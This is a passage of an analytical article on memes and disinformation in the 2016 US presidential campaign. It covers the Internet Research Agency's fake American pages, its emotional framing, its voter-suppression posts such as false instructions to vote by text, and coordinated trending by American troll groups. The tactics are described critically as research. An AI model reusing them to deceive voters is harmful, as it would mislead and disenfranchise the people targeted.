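# Memes as a vehicle for disinformation in the 2016 US presidential campaign: emotional framing, bots and trolls

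## Background: memes, the accounts that spread them, and the 2016 campaign

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, in which the Republican Donald Trump defeated the Democrat Hillary Clinton, Americans argued about the candidates partly through memes, which are images, usually captioned, that people copy, alter and share online. Supporters of Trump and of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, made many of them, as did the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff ran fake American accounts before and after the vote. Researchers agree that some of the images were misleading and that some of the people who posted them meant to mislead, but they agree far less on how many voters saw the images and whether any vote changed as a result. Journalists and politicians have made the argument worse by using "bot", "troll" and "disinformation" for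 several different things.

### What a meme is, and why it suits deception

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976, by analogy with the gene, for any unit of culture that passes from person to person. Online, the word now mostly means pictures. A typical kind is the image macro, which *Meme creation and sharing processes* (2014) defines as a digital image with captions embedded along the top and bottom. It looks a little like a political cartoon, but users can modify a meme for their own purposes, as Heiskanen points out in *Meme-ing Electoral Participation*.

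Memes have practical advantages for someone who wants to deceive, most obviously speed. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues describe the format as "big image, not much text" in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, their 2018 analysis of IRA posts for the US Senate. A reader can take in a meme while scrolling. It delivers its whole message in the feed, while a false news article can do little until someone clicks on it. Because a meme needs no click, outside researchers have no clicks to count.

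Memes are also easy to steal. Two of the IRA's Facebook pages, Secured Borders and Stop A.I., posted the same meme, each with its own logo, and DiResta and colleagues traced the picture to a 2014 forum post, presumably by a real American. Impostor pages were hard to spot because they carried the same pictures as the pages of sincere people. By 2014, websites such as quickmeme.com had made it easier to generate a new image macro than to edit a finished one, so "altering" a meme often meant putting new words on a familiar picture.

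MediaWell's *Who Will Win the 2020 Meme War?* (2020), an essay on a Social Science Research Council research site, puts anonymous authorship first among the qualities of popular memes. Readers who cannot see who made a meme have no specific person to distrust, and if someone objects, the poster can say it was a joke. The essay describes how, during the 2020 campaign, Trump shared a doctored video in which Joe Biden appeared to play an anti-police song at a rally. His campaign's spokesman, Tim Murtaugh, answered complaints with "What it is is an internet meme." Wardle observes in *The Age of Information Disorder* that people who spread disinformation deliberately label it as satire so that fact-checkers will leave it alone.

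Heiskanen notes, however, that people have to "get" a meme, so memes work best among peers who already agree. An image that a committed supporter understands in two seconds may mean nothing to an undecided voter. This limits how well memes can persuade, even when they spread widely.

### Emotional framing

Emotional framing means presenting a subject so that it arouses a particular feeling, such as anger, fear, disgust, pride or amusement. A photograph of a homeless veteran arouses pity if the caption is about a local shelter, but anger if it is about what the government spends on refugees. Both captions could be accurate, so this kind of framing is not deceit, and every campaign uses it.

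Emotional framing matters here because emotion may drive people to share. FuJo's *First Draft Report*, an Irish media research institute's summary of a 2017 report for the Council of Europe, identifies contempt, anger and fear as the emotions behind the most successful problematic content. MediaWell gives more weight to pleasure, saying that people remember memes that made them feel good and gave them a sense of belonging. It adds that offensive pro-Trump memes spread partly because opponents shared them in anger or disbelief. Both accounts are plausible, but neither piece provides measurements. Choosing between them would require counts of real reactions and controlled experiments.

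### Misleading without a false sentence

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to mislead people. Misinformation is the same content spread without that intention, for instance by a voter who believes it. Propaganda is a broader term for communication designed to win people over to a cause, and it can be true. Satire exaggerates to mock and relies on the audience to notice the exaggeration.

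Scholars define disinformation slightly differently. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, use "dis-information" only for falsehoods that people share to cause harm, and add "mal-information" for genuine information shared for the same purpose. Jack, in *Lexicon of Lies*, a glossary for journalists and policymakers, defines disinformation more broadly as information that is "deliberately false or misleading".

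A meme can mislead without stating anything false. For example, someone might take a real photograph of a crowd pushing through a border fence in southern Europe and add the caption "Remember this on November 8." The caption cannot be false because it is an instruction, but many American readers will conclude that the photograph shows the border with Mexico. *DisinfoMeme* (2022), a dataset of memes from Reddit, contains a real example of this type, in which readers infer an inaccurate claim that appears nowhere in the text. The researchers treated the problem as a matter of degree. They averaged the scores that three paid workers gave each image and set a fairly low threshold for calling it disinformation.

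In *Beyond “Bots” and “Trolls”*, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington judges whole campaigns rather than single items. She quotes Ladislav Bittman's description of most campaigns as "a carefully designed mixture of facts, half-truths, exaggerations, and deliberate lies". This description fits the IRA's campaign well. Most posts on its Facebook and Instagram accounts encouraged group feeling, with political messages scattered among them, so someone checking the posts one at a time would pass most of them.

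All these definitions depend on intent, which social scientists can seldom establish, according to MediaWell's *Defining “Disinformation”*. It therefore suggests discussing disinformation and misinformation together. The IRA is a rare exception because US prosecutors could quote its internal description of its work as "information warfare against the United States of America". Researchers seldom have such evidence about anonymous posters on message boards.

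### Bots, cyborgs and trolls

A bot is a social media account run by software. A cyborg is an account run partly by a person and partly by software. A troll is a person who posts to provoke or deceive, and a state-sponsored troll is paid to do so under a false identity. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, in its volume on social media, stresses that a troll is "a real person sitting behind a keyboard".

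After the election, many people stopped making that distinction. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, found British and American commentators using "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably. They would prefer "sockpuppet" for a false account that a person runs by hand. They also explain the statistic, still in circulation, that bots produce more than half of all web traffic. Most of those bots are programs that do tasks such as indexing pages for search engines and never exchange messages with people. "Bot" also became an insult. SecurityWeek's *Cyborgs, Trolls and Bots* describes a Trump supporter in New Jersey whose opponents called him a Russian bot so often that Twitter suspended his account more than once and made him verify that he was human.

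The confusion affects the numbers too, because "Russian bots" in 2016 could refer to either of two groups of accounts that behaved very differently. *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (2018) describes the 2,752 Twitter accounts on the Senate's list as cyborgs, meaning that people operated them at least in part. DiResta and colleagues, who used a later list of 3,841 IRA accounts, also stress human-run personas that argued with real users and joined in hashtag games. In January 2018, however, Twitter reported that more than 50,000 automated accounts linked to Russia had tweeted about the election.

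"Cyborg" is the least settled of the three words, because nobody has fixed how much automation it takes. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets with an ordinary tool like Tweetdeck, or a broadcaster whose account posts headlines automatically under occasional supervision. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites a more measurable definition from 2024 by Ng and colleagues, who call an account a cyborg if it switches between bot-like and human-like behaviour from one time window to the next. Under this definition, however, which accounts count as cyborgs depends on the detection software researchers use.

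### Who was behind the accounts

An account's label does not identify who was behind its posts. Some of the people who spread misleading memes in 2016 were paid IRA staff who worked from an office and posed as Americans. Others were Americans acting on their own, who used message boards and chat servers to make images and plan how to spread them. Some of these Americans circulated images with false instructions for voting by text message, which later became the subject of a federal trial. Ordinary users who saw an image, liked it and passed it on are the hardest to classify.

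Starbird calls this last group "unwitting crowds" and considers them essential to the success of such campaigns. In her view, disinformation remains disinformation no matter who spreads it, whereas on a strict reading of the usual definition, the same image becomes misinformation once a sincere voter shares it. Her approach is more useful for tracing a campaign, but the strict definition is better for judging individuals, who may simply have believed a friend's post.

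The IRA took memes from Turning Point USA, a conservative American organisation, and replaced the branding with its own. According to MediaWell, it also drew on pro-Trump forums on Reddit. A meme may therefore have been made by an American and spread by Russians without its audience knowing either fact.

### The platforms in 2016

Facebook had the largest audience. Users followed friends and public pages, and could share a post with a click. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 128 million Facebook users in the United States produced nearly nine billion interactions about the election during the campaign season. Instagram, which Facebook owned, consisted almost entirely of pictures and had no built-in button for sharing someone else's post. Users "regrammed" an image by posting it again themselves, and found new accounts through hashtags. The IRA often attached dozens of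 hashtags to a single post.

Twitter was smaller and more public, and journalists watched it closely. Americans sent roughly a billion tweets and retweets about the election between August 2015 and Election Day. Twitter also let outside programs post through an open interface, which is a large part of why it had so many bots.

Reddit and 4chan served more as places to make memes. Reddit is a collection of forums whose members vote posts up or down, and one of them, The_Donald, was a centre of pro-Trump activity. 4chan is a message board where people post anonymously, and its politics board is called /pol/. MediaWell describes how memes "trade up the chain" from anonymous boards like these to social media, and eventually into a politician's own campaign materials.

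People spread memes between sites by saving an image from one and uploading it to another. The new copy carried no link to the old one, so researchers have to match the images themselves. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) did this and found that Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that many pro-Trump posters had adopted, was among the most popular memes on /pol/, Reddit, Twitter and the smaller network Gab. A meme's presence on all of these sites does not show where it started or how it spread between them, which takes a different kind of analysis to establish.

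### From the primaries to the disclosures

Memes were easy to spot from early in the primaries, but the public learned about the Russian accounts mostly after the vote. The main official report on those accounts came out almost three years after the election (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media*, 2019).

| Date | Event |
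|---|---|
| 2014 | Two IRA operatives travel to the United States to gather intelligence. |
| August 2015 | The primary debates begin. |
| February 2016 | Primary voting begins. *The Washington Post* calls the contest "the most-memed election in U.S. history". |
| May 2016 | The "Bernie Sanders Dank Meme Stash", which two college students founded, nears 450,000 followers. |
| July 2016 | The parties nominate Trump and Clinton. Pro-Trump meme-makers turn on Clinton's campaign. |
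| September 2016 | Clinton's campaign publishes an explanation of Pepe the Frog. |
| October 2016 | *The New York Times* reports a surge of pro-Trump memes from 4chan and Reddit. |
| November 8, 2016 | Trump wins the election. |
| January 6, 2017 | US intelligence agencies publish their assessment that Russia tried to damage Clinton's chances. |
| Autumn 2017 | The platforms finish removing the IRA accounts known at the time, and their representatives testify to Congress. |
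| January 2018 | Twitter reports the 50,000 automated accounts. |
| February 2018 | Special Counsel Robert Mueller's prosecutors charge the IRA and 13 Russians. |
| December 2018 | Two research teams publish analyses of the data that the platforms gave the Senate. |
| October 8, 2019 | The Senate committee publishes its volume on social media. |

Even the date the companies handed over those data is uncertain. New Knowledge's *The Disinformation Report*, the web summary of DiResta and colleagues' work, gives late 2017, while the full analysis gives March 2018. More importantly, the platforms chose which accounts to include without explaining how they had identified them, and much of the later research depends on that choice.

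### Four questions

Claims about the influence of these memes tend to conflate four questions that require different evidence: what people posted, who saw it, who shared it, and whether it changed anyone's attitudes or vote.

Researchers can answer the first question fairly well from archives, at least for accounts that the platforms identified. The second concerns exposure, meaning that a post appeared in someone's feed, whether or not the person read it. Public figures for exposure have changed a great deal. Facebook at first said that a few million people had seen advertisements from the Russian-linked pages. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, outside researchers then used Facebook's advertising tools to conclude that people had seen the pages' posts more than a hundred million times, but others objected that automated accounts might have produced some of those views. Part of the gap arises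 because the first figure counted people who saw advertisements, while the second counted views of posts.

Engagement, the sum of likes, shares, comments, replies and retweets, is relevant to the third question, but only shares and retweets involve passing a post on. Engagement is also a poor guide to exposure. Facebook estimated that IRA content reached 126 million people on Facebook and 20 million on Instagram, but DiResta and colleagues counted 76.5 million engagements on Facebook and 187 million on Instagram. Perhaps pictures did better on Instagram because it was built for them. The researchers also say the IRA may have bought some of the reactions from click farms, businesses that sell fake engagement.

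They answer the fourth question, whether the operation swayed voters, with "we can't tell from this data". The platforms had not given them users' comments or any record of how people came to follow the accounts. This information would have helped show who was paying attention and how they responded, but not how anyone voted.

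## The Internet Research Agency: platform archives and official inquiries

Of everyone who posted misleading memes in 2016, the staff of the IRA left the fullest records. American prosecutors quoted their internal instructions and emails, former employees talked to reporters, and Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the US Senate copies of the false accounts' posts. This material is enough to reconstruct in some detail how the company worked, but there is far less evidence about the people who saw the posts.

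### The company and its instructions

The IRA registered as a Russian company in July 2013 and took an office at 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg the next year. According to the February 2018 indictment, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces in full, it had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, computing and finance. Its money came from Concord, a pair of companies that Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled. The Senate Intelligence Committee notes that Prigozhin's many state catering contracts earned him the nickname "Putin's Chef". Concord recorded the payments as software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts.

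Estimates of the company's size vary widely. Adrian Chen, who investigated it for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2015, put the staff at 400. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018), a set of profiles of the accused, gives about 500. DiResta and colleagues write that the IRA employed and trained more than a thousand people, perhaps counting everyone who had ever worked there. Most of the staff probably worked on countries other than the United States. The American team, which staff called the "translator project", had a little over 80 members in July 2016, according to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*.

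The best-known figure for the IRA's spending, a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million, does not isolate what its American work cost. The IRA submitted that budget to Concord in September 2016, and the Senate committee treats it as the company's running cost. But it covered all of Project Lakhta, Concord's name for a programme that also targeted audiences in Russia and elsewhere. In a second criminal case later in 2018, the Justice Department stated that only some of the project's activities concerned the United States. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, the accused in that case, Elena Khusyaynova, managed the project's spending down to the office furniture.

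Former employees describe working to quotas and written instructions. On each shift, Ludmila Savchuk had to write five political posts, ten non-political ones and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. Another employee told *The Guardian* that staff wrote about cakes or music they liked and added a political post "every now and then". Each morning, staff received written assignments that included the conclusion to reach. The English-language staff earned the most, up to about $1,000 a month. Much of this testimony, which the Senate committee collected from press reports, concerns people who wrote in Russian for Russians.

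Prosecutors describe a similar routine for the American team. Its "specialists" worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and had lists of American holidays. Managers checked whether posts sounded authentic, advised on the mix of text, graphics and video, and tracked likes and comments.

The political instructions became more specific over time. In May 2014 the stated goal was to spread distrust "towards the candidates and the political system in general". On February 10, 2016, managers told staff to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary and the rest", except Sanders and Trump. In September a reviewer faulted the person who ran Secured Borders, an anti-immigration page on Facebook, for publishing too few attacks on Clinton.

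Staff also did research in person. Two employees toured nine states in June 2014 after telling the State Department that the trip was personal. Two years later, a Texas activist advised an IRA employee posing as an American to focus on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida". Staff then adopted the phrase, although the advice was common knowledge in the United States. They seem to have understood memes better than electoral politics. DiResta and colleagues found Pepe the Frog on the IRA's pages for young right-wing readers but not on those for older conservatives.

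From June 2016 the staff also persuaded real Americans to hold rallies. For rallies in Florida that August, they paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. Their Facebook advertisements for the Florida rallies reached more than 59,000 users in the state, and about 8,300 clicked on them.

### The charges and the inquiries

Mueller's grand jury charged 13 Russians and three companies with conspiring to defraud the United States, and also charged some of them with fraud and identity theft. An indictment is an accusation, and prosecutors choose what to put in it, but this one quotes one of the accused directly. In September 2017 Irina Kaverzina, who ran several false American personas, wrote to a relative that she had created "all these pictures and posts", and that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

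This evidence never went before a jury. Concord Management pleaded not guilty through its lawyers in a Washington court, but in March 2020, weeks before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the charges against both Concord companies. It argued that Concord was using the case to obtain sensitive information while facing no real prospect of punishment. The charges against the IRA and the 13 individuals remained, but the defendants were out of reach in Russia. After years of denials, Prigozhin said in February 2023 that he had founded the IRA. He died in a plane crash that August.

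Mueller's final report, published in April 2019, gave much the same account of the company. He concluded that the IRA had favoured Trump and disparaged Clinton, but found no evidence that any American had knowingly coordinated with it. Some Trump campaign workers did help with rallies, believing they were dealing with fellow activists.

The Senate committee went further than the 2018 indictment, in which prosecutors named Prigozhin's companies as the source of the money but did not allege that the Russian government gave the orders. The committee found that the IRA acted "at the direction of the Kremlin" and called President Vladimir Putin's denial false. It redacted much of the supporting evidence in the public version, so readers cannot fully check this finding. The committee also described the IRA's activity as almost invariably supportive of Trump and noted attacks on his Republican rivals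 Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio and Jeb Bush.

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, stole the Democratic emails in an operation separate from the IRA's posts. But IRA staff promoted WikiLeaks, the site that published the emails. DiResta and colleagues point to a small burst of posts praising its founder, Julian Assange, on October 4, 2016, days before a major release. They suggest that the IRA may have had orders to prepare audiences for the release, but the timing is the only evidence they give.

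In July 2025 the CIA published a review of how analysts had written the January 2017 intelligence assessment. The reviewers criticised the rushed drafting and the high confidence that the CIA and FBI had placed in the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump win. They did not reject the finding that Russia had interfered. Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released an older report by the Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee, who also disputed the judgment about Putin's preference. Both documents mainly concern what Putin wanted and how analysts used secret sources. The evidence that the IRA ran the accounts, and of what it posted on them, comes from other sources.

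### What the platforms handed over

Two teams analysed the platforms' data for the Senate. DiResta and colleagues were mostly based at New Knowledge, a cybersecurity company. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues at Oxford University and Graphika, a firm that maps social networks, wrote *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*. The New Knowledge team used software to read the words in images and group similar pictures, then reviewed by hand about 67,000 memes from Facebook and more than 100,000 from Instagram. The Oxford team concentrated on timing, advertising and which accounts mentioned one another.

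DiResta and colleagues arrived at these totals:

| Platform | Pages or accounts | Posts | Engagements | Posts naming Clinton or Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 81 | 61,483 | 76.5 million | about 7% |
| Instagram | 133 | 116,205 | 187.3 million | about 18% |
| Twitter | 3,841 | 10.4 million | 72.8 million, on original tweets only | about 6% |

Howard and colleagues count 67,502 Facebook posts. The New Knowledge figure covers unique posts, so duplicates in the files may explain the gap.

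The Twitter row looks more alarming than it should. Howard and colleagues analysed about 8.5 million of the tweets and found that at least 57% were in Russian and 36% in English, or roughly three million English tweets over several years. Some of those came from accounts that posted motivational sayings. Some of the 73 million engagements presumably came from Russians reacting to Russian-language tweets.

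The Oxford team's own summary has a similar problem. The team claims there that over 30 million users shared the IRA's posts, but it counted about 31 million shares on Facebook. Hundreds of those could have come from a single user, and the team acknowledges that its data could not show how many different people were involved.

Only 33 of the 81 Facebook pages had more than a thousand followers, and the 20 most popular received over 99% of the engagement. But the page Being Patriotic alone collected 6.4 million likes, and twelve Instagram accounts passed 100,000 followers.

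The Senate committee concluded that the IRA targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. This is true if targeting is measured by effort. DiResta and colleagues counted 30 Facebook pages aimed at Black audiences, 25 at the right and seven at the left, and found that 1,063 of the 1,107 YouTube videos concerned Black Lives Matter and police brutality. On Facebook, though, conservatives responded more. Five of the ten pages with the most engagement were right-leaning, and two were for Black audiences. Howard and colleagues also found that half of the posts from the ten most successful Facebook campaigns before the election were aimed at conservatives. Twitter accounts posing as liberals and as conservatives shared internet addresses, which indicates that staff sometimes ran both from the same place.

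### How the staff built a page

Staff began by watching real American groups. Prosecutors say staff recorded each group's size, how often it posted and how many comments a typical post received. They then invented organisations or borrowed the names of existing ones, such as United Muslims of America and Black Guns Matter. DiResta and colleagues suggest that a borrowed name protected staff if a follower searched for it.

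Next they gave the organisation a logo and accounts on several platforms. Black Matters, only a mid-sized effort, had a website, two Facebook addresses, an Instagram account, 95 YouTube videos, a podcast and a set of Facebook stickers. To find followers, staff bought advertisements, added popular hashtags to posts and used their pages to promote one another. Someone who followed one page for Black readers was likely to see material from dozens more, mixed with work from real Black media. DiResta and colleagues found much less of this cross-promotion among right-wing Facebook pages, although right-wing Instagram accounts did refer followers to "partners".

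Most of the posts followers then saw were pleasant. Heart of Texas posted pictures in the shape of the state and landscape photographs of flowers. Blacktivist posted videos of family affection, and United Muslims of America wrote about the history and values of Islam. Such posts gave people a reason to keep following. Staff reused successful content, sometimes posting the same picture again months later.

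Howard and colleagues found that the pages Blacktivist and United Muslims of America rarely mentioned the candidates during the primaries, when their output was growing. By the autumn, Blacktivist was attacking Clinton directly. The researchers suggest that the earlier posts may have served to gather an audience for the later ones. The timing is consistent with this, but no planning document in the published evidence sets out such a sequence for individual pages.

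The right-wing pages fit this pattern less closely because they did not always win their readers' trust before attacking outsiders. In 2015 they mostly published patriotic slogans and admiring stories about the armed forces, but they also published posts that exaggerated the dangers of immigration or called President Obama a Muslim. Heart of Texas at some point moved from state pride to the claim that America was "turning into islamic state". That post had about 20,000 shares in the exhibits that the Senate Intelligence Committee published for a hearing in August 2018.

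Once a page had loyal followers, staff advertised to them for writers, photographers and people to hand out leaflets, and offered free self-defence classes. The Army of Jesus page offered counselling for sexual addiction. DiResta and colleagues point out that this could have produced material for blackmail, but give no example of anyone being blackmailed.

The staff also improvised often. Army of Jesus appears to have started on Instagram in January 2015 as an account for jokes about Kermit the Frog. That August, a staff member writing as Homer Simpson announced that he was taking over. The religious posts began only in January 2016, after 915 other posts. DiResta and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook may have assigned the early posts to the wrong account, but they found similar changes elsewhere. Another Instagram account posted local news about Jackson, Mississippi, for a year, stopped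 posting, and resumed the day after the election, posing as a Black gun-rights group.

### Memes for four audiences

The homeless-veterans meme from Being Patriotic is a good example of the material for right-leaning readers. Staff posted it on September 8, 2016, with a message claiming that at least 50,000 homeless veterans were dying in the streets while liberals wanted to bring in 620,000 refugees. The message moves from pity to anger in one sentence. Only the word "but" connects the two numbers, yet a reader comes away thinking that helping refugees means abandoning veterans. Howard and colleagues note that the IRA often used unsourced figures in this way. In their appendices, they count 640,390 shares of the post and only 73,167 likes. Likes outnumbered shares across the IRA's Facebook posts overall, so people were unusually keen to pass this one on.

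Black users saw a great deal of material that appealed to pride. On June 11, 2017, an Instagram account called @blackstagram__ posted a picture with the question "What is your color?" The post advertised Kahmune, a Black-owned leather-goods company, and contained nothing false or political. It became the IRA's most-liked Instagram post, with 254,179 likes. Before the election, the IRA had used similar accounts to turn pride into resentment. On October 29, 2016, Blacktivist told its followers "ONLY VOTES MATTER TO HILLARY CLINTON", a play on the name of Black Lives Matter. Readers who already felt that politicians took Black voters for granted could agree without being told anything false.

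The IRA's Army of Jesus account posted devotional images for Christians. Its picture of Jesus from March 2, 2016, received 87,750 likes, the most of any IRA post on Instagram before the election. Staff posted the same picture again in June, and it received 84,469 likes. DiResta and colleagues also describe a meme of Jesus in a Trump campaign hat, which the IRA posted on an account for Christians. The meme uses an existing religious loyalty to promote Trump without giving any reason to support him.

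The IRA used its United Muslims of America page to appeal to pride among Muslims and fear among conservatives. Most of the posts encouraged Muslims to take pride in their faith. In July 2016 staff used the page to promote a rally in Washington called "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims". They ordered a poster of Clinton beside a quotation in which she supposedly praised Sharia law as "a powerful new direction of freedom", and recruited an American to carry it. The invitation seemed friendly to Clinton, but the poster was likely to frighten conservatives who saw a photograph of it. DiResta and colleagues read the whole event as an attack on her, which seems right given the rest of the page. By November the page was appealing to a sense of betrayal instead, with posts saying that American Muslims were boycotting the election because Clinton wanted to continue a war on Muslims.

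Outright falsehoods could also spread widely. In January 2017 the page Stop A.I. ("Stop All Invaders") claimed that a 1952 law had banned Sharia and that Obama had refused to enforce it. About 312,600 people or accounts shared the post. The claim gave readers something to fear, someone to blame and a request to make of the new president. Separating the effect of the emotion from the effect of the page's size requires a statistical comparison of many posts, because share counts alone cannot distinguish them.

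### Three ways to discourage a vote

DiResta and colleagues sort the IRA's voter suppression messages into three kinds. The first, "malicious misdirection", is giving people false information about how to vote. @MRNyc2015, a Twitter persona posing as a liberal gay man, used Clinton's slogans and told her supporters to skip the line and vote online, which was impossible. The account repeated this dozens of times, apparently to little effect. Another account told individual users that anyone who had voted for Sanders in the primaries could not vote for Clinton in November. Others posted instructions for voting by text message, a trick that American trolls also used.

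The second kind directed voters to a candidate who could not win. On November 3 the IRA bought an advertisement for a Blacktivist post that urged people to vote for Jill Stein of the Green Party and called this "not a wasted vote". In the third kind, staff told people not to vote. In October the account Woke Blacks argued that Black voters would be "better off without voting AT ALL" than choosing the lesser of two devils. On the day before the election another Instagram account told Black readers "DON'T VOTE!" and received 453 likes and comments, very few by the IRA's standards.

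These messages deceive people in different ways. A false voting procedure would be a lie no matter who posted it. An argument for Stein or for a boycott is ordinary political speech when an American sincerely makes it, as many did in 2016. Here it was deceptive because a Russian employee was pretending to be a disappointed Black voter.

On Facebook and Instagram, the IRA aimed the suppression messages almost entirely at Black users. In the same weeks, it targeted right-wing users with claims of voter fraud. DiResta and colleagues counted 109 Facebook posts on the subject, 71 of them from the month before the election, which included warnings that Clinton would steal the election and that civil war might be preferable. IRA staff also advertised a telephone hotline for reporting fraud. The evident purpose was to anger right-wing users into voting while discouraging Black users from doing so.

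The platforms had been vague in public about whether the IRA had created content to discourage voting, and according to DiResta and colleagues, one company avoided telling Congress. The IRA's posts show that it had, though several drew little reaction, which suggests caution about their importance.

### Paid advertisements and unpaid posts

Early news coverage focused on advertisements, partly because Facebook mentioned them first. VICE News' *Here are Russian trolls' 10 most viral Facebook posts targeting Americans* describes how Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee later released all 3,519 of them. Facebook put their cost at about $100,000 over two years. The unpaid posts drew far more reactions.

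The advertisements mostly served to bring people to a page. The most successful one simply promoted Back the Badge, a page supporting the police. It cost about $1,750, appeared more than 1.3 million times and attracted some 73,000 clicks. Prosecutors quoted much harsher examples in their indictment, such as "Hillary Clinton Doesn't Deserve the Black Vote" from May 2016. They had a legal reason to choose advertisements that named candidates, because US law bars foreigners from spending money to influence a federal election. The indictment alone therefore gives an exaggerated idea of how often the advertisements mentioned candidates.

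The IRA selected audiences with the same tools as any other advertiser. Facebook lets advertisers target people by interests such as "Veterans" or "Malcolm X" and sets prices by auction. Howard and colleagues grouped 2,855 of the IRA's advertisements by intended audience. The largest group, 841 advertisements about African American politics and culture, cost about 906 rubles each, or roughly $14. The 166 aimed at conservatives cost about $93 each. The IRA therefore spent more in total on the conservative group, but those advertisements were shown 2.9 million times, compared with 13.6 million for the largest group.

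Only 760 of the advertisements targeted people by location. Swing states made up about a third of the locations chosen, but Howard and colleagues think that the IRA cared more about cities with large Black populations, or places such as Ferguson, Missouri, where a police shooting had led to protests. One exception was a set of advertisements that promoted a pro-Trump rally to coal miners in Pennsylvania. It appeared on screens 1,225 times, which could hardly have affected a statewide result.

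DiResta and colleagues were impressed that 90% of the advertisements with recorded spending had a higher click rate than the Facebook average. This suggests that the agency's staff chose their audiences well. But the average covers all industries, so the difference may also reflect that people are more willing to "like" a page about their own identity than to buy a product such as insurance.

It is harder to tell how much the unpaid posts relied on the advertisements for their audience. Back the Badge had 110,912 followers but only about 73,000 clicks on all its advertisements, so many people must have found it some other way. Brown Power, a page for Mexican Americans, had nearly 695,000 clicks and only about 204,000 followers. Facebook told the Senate that its recommendation system had promoted IRA pages but was "not the primary way" people found them. Outsiders lack the records to check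 this. The Senate committee's conclusion that advertisements "were not key" is fair as a description of their volume, but a small amount of advertising can still help a new page get started.

### Gaps in the archives

The platforms did not explain how they identified the accounts on their lists of IRA accounts, and Twitter's list appears to include a couple of genuine users. The lists may also be incomplete, since DiResta and colleagues found still-active automated accounts that behaved like some of those listed.

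The companies also differed in what they supplied. Facebook sent posts from public pages but, according to Howard and colleagues, withheld the IRA's personal profiles and groups. The material it sent was only in English. Google turned spreadsheets into PDF files and images that a computer could not easily read. Reddit, Tumblr and Pinterest also had IRA accounts, but the Senate's request did not cover them. Comparisons between platforms partly reflect these choices about which data to request and supply.

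The missing comments are a serious loss for studying emotion. Stop A.I. received more than 770,000 comments on Facebook, but researchers don't know whether people wrote "Amen" or "This is fake". The suspicion that the IRA bought some reactions comes partly from a few Instagram accounts that mention what looks like a working click farm. Facebook gave the researchers no data on fake likes, so DiResta and colleagues assumed that the Facebook reactions came from real people. BuzzFeed News' *Russia’s “Propaganda War” On US Social Media Is Ongoing, New Reports Say* reports that when both teams' findings appeared, Facebook replied that Congress and the intelligence agencies were "best placed" to judge the IRA's motives. That may be true, but only the platforms had the comments that could help show how people responded to the posts.

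Timing is the biggest problem for claims about the election, because the IRA became more active after the vote. Its Instagram output rose by 238% in the following six months. All five of its most-liked Instagram posts date from the summer of 2017, so the figure of 187 million engagements is a poor measure of what voters had seen by November 2016. On Facebook, 54% of the shares in the Oxford team's yearly table are from 2017.

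Sources disagree on the date of the IRA's most-shared Facebook post, a meme about guns and the South from the page South United, with 956,007 shares. Howard and colleagues date it September 3, 2017, while DiResta and colleagues and the Senate's hearing exhibits give March 9, 2016. The earlier date is more likely, because the last Facebook post in DiResta and colleagues' data is from August 28, 2017. The difference in day and month might come from reading 3/9 in British rather than American order, but that would not explain the difference in year.

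## American trolls: trial records and fieldwork

The IRA's archives contain many posts but very little about what their writers were thinking. No such archive exists for the American trolls of 2016, but trial evidence shows some of them planning in private. In 2021 the Justice Department charged one of them, Douglass Mackey, over images that told Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. Prosecutors later put hundreds of tweets and private messages into evidence. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025.

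Prosecutors chose the trial exhibits to prove a conspiracy. emptywheel's *Prosecutorial Discretion in the Age of Shitlords and “Psychological Loldongs Terrorism”* (2023), a legal commentator's post about the exhibits, notes that the versions the jury saw left out much of the groups' racist and misogynist language. The government also introduced no related threads from 4chan or The_Donald. The trolls in the exhibits therefore seem more focused and much more polite than they were.

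### Ricky Vaughn and the private groups

Mackey worked as an economics analyst for a small firm in Brooklyn until June 2016. In 2014, aged 24, he began tweeting as "Ricky Vaughn", after Charlie Sheen's character in the baseball film *Major League*, with a profile picture of Sheen in a red "Make America Great Again" cap. According to the Second Circuit's appeal opinion, *United States v. Mackey* (2025), he had 51,000 followers by September 2016 and posted hundreds of tweets and retweets a day. In February 2016, researchers at MIT ranked him 107th among the election's 150 top influencers, just below Senator Elizabeth Warren. He testified that nobody paid him for his tweeting, according to the Eastern District of New York's *Transcript of Criminal Cause for Trial* (2023).

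Much of the planning took place in direct-message groups on Twitter, which people could join only by invitation. Mackey, who belonged to dozens of these groups, thought that each could hold about 50 people. Three became central to the case: the War Room, Micro Chat and Madman #2. Members posted images for others to use, suggested changes and discussed how to make a topic trend. Twitter's list of trending topics favoured subjects that many accounts took up at once, so a few dozen people who tweeted all day could hope to start a trend by agreeing on a hashtag.

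One member, known only as Microchip, specialised in this. The Daily Dot, citing 2017 reporting by BuzzFeed News, describes him flooding Twitter with tweets about a single subject and urging others to do the same in long threads and private messages. On November 2, 2016, he recommended the War Room as the most active group for getting content retweeted.

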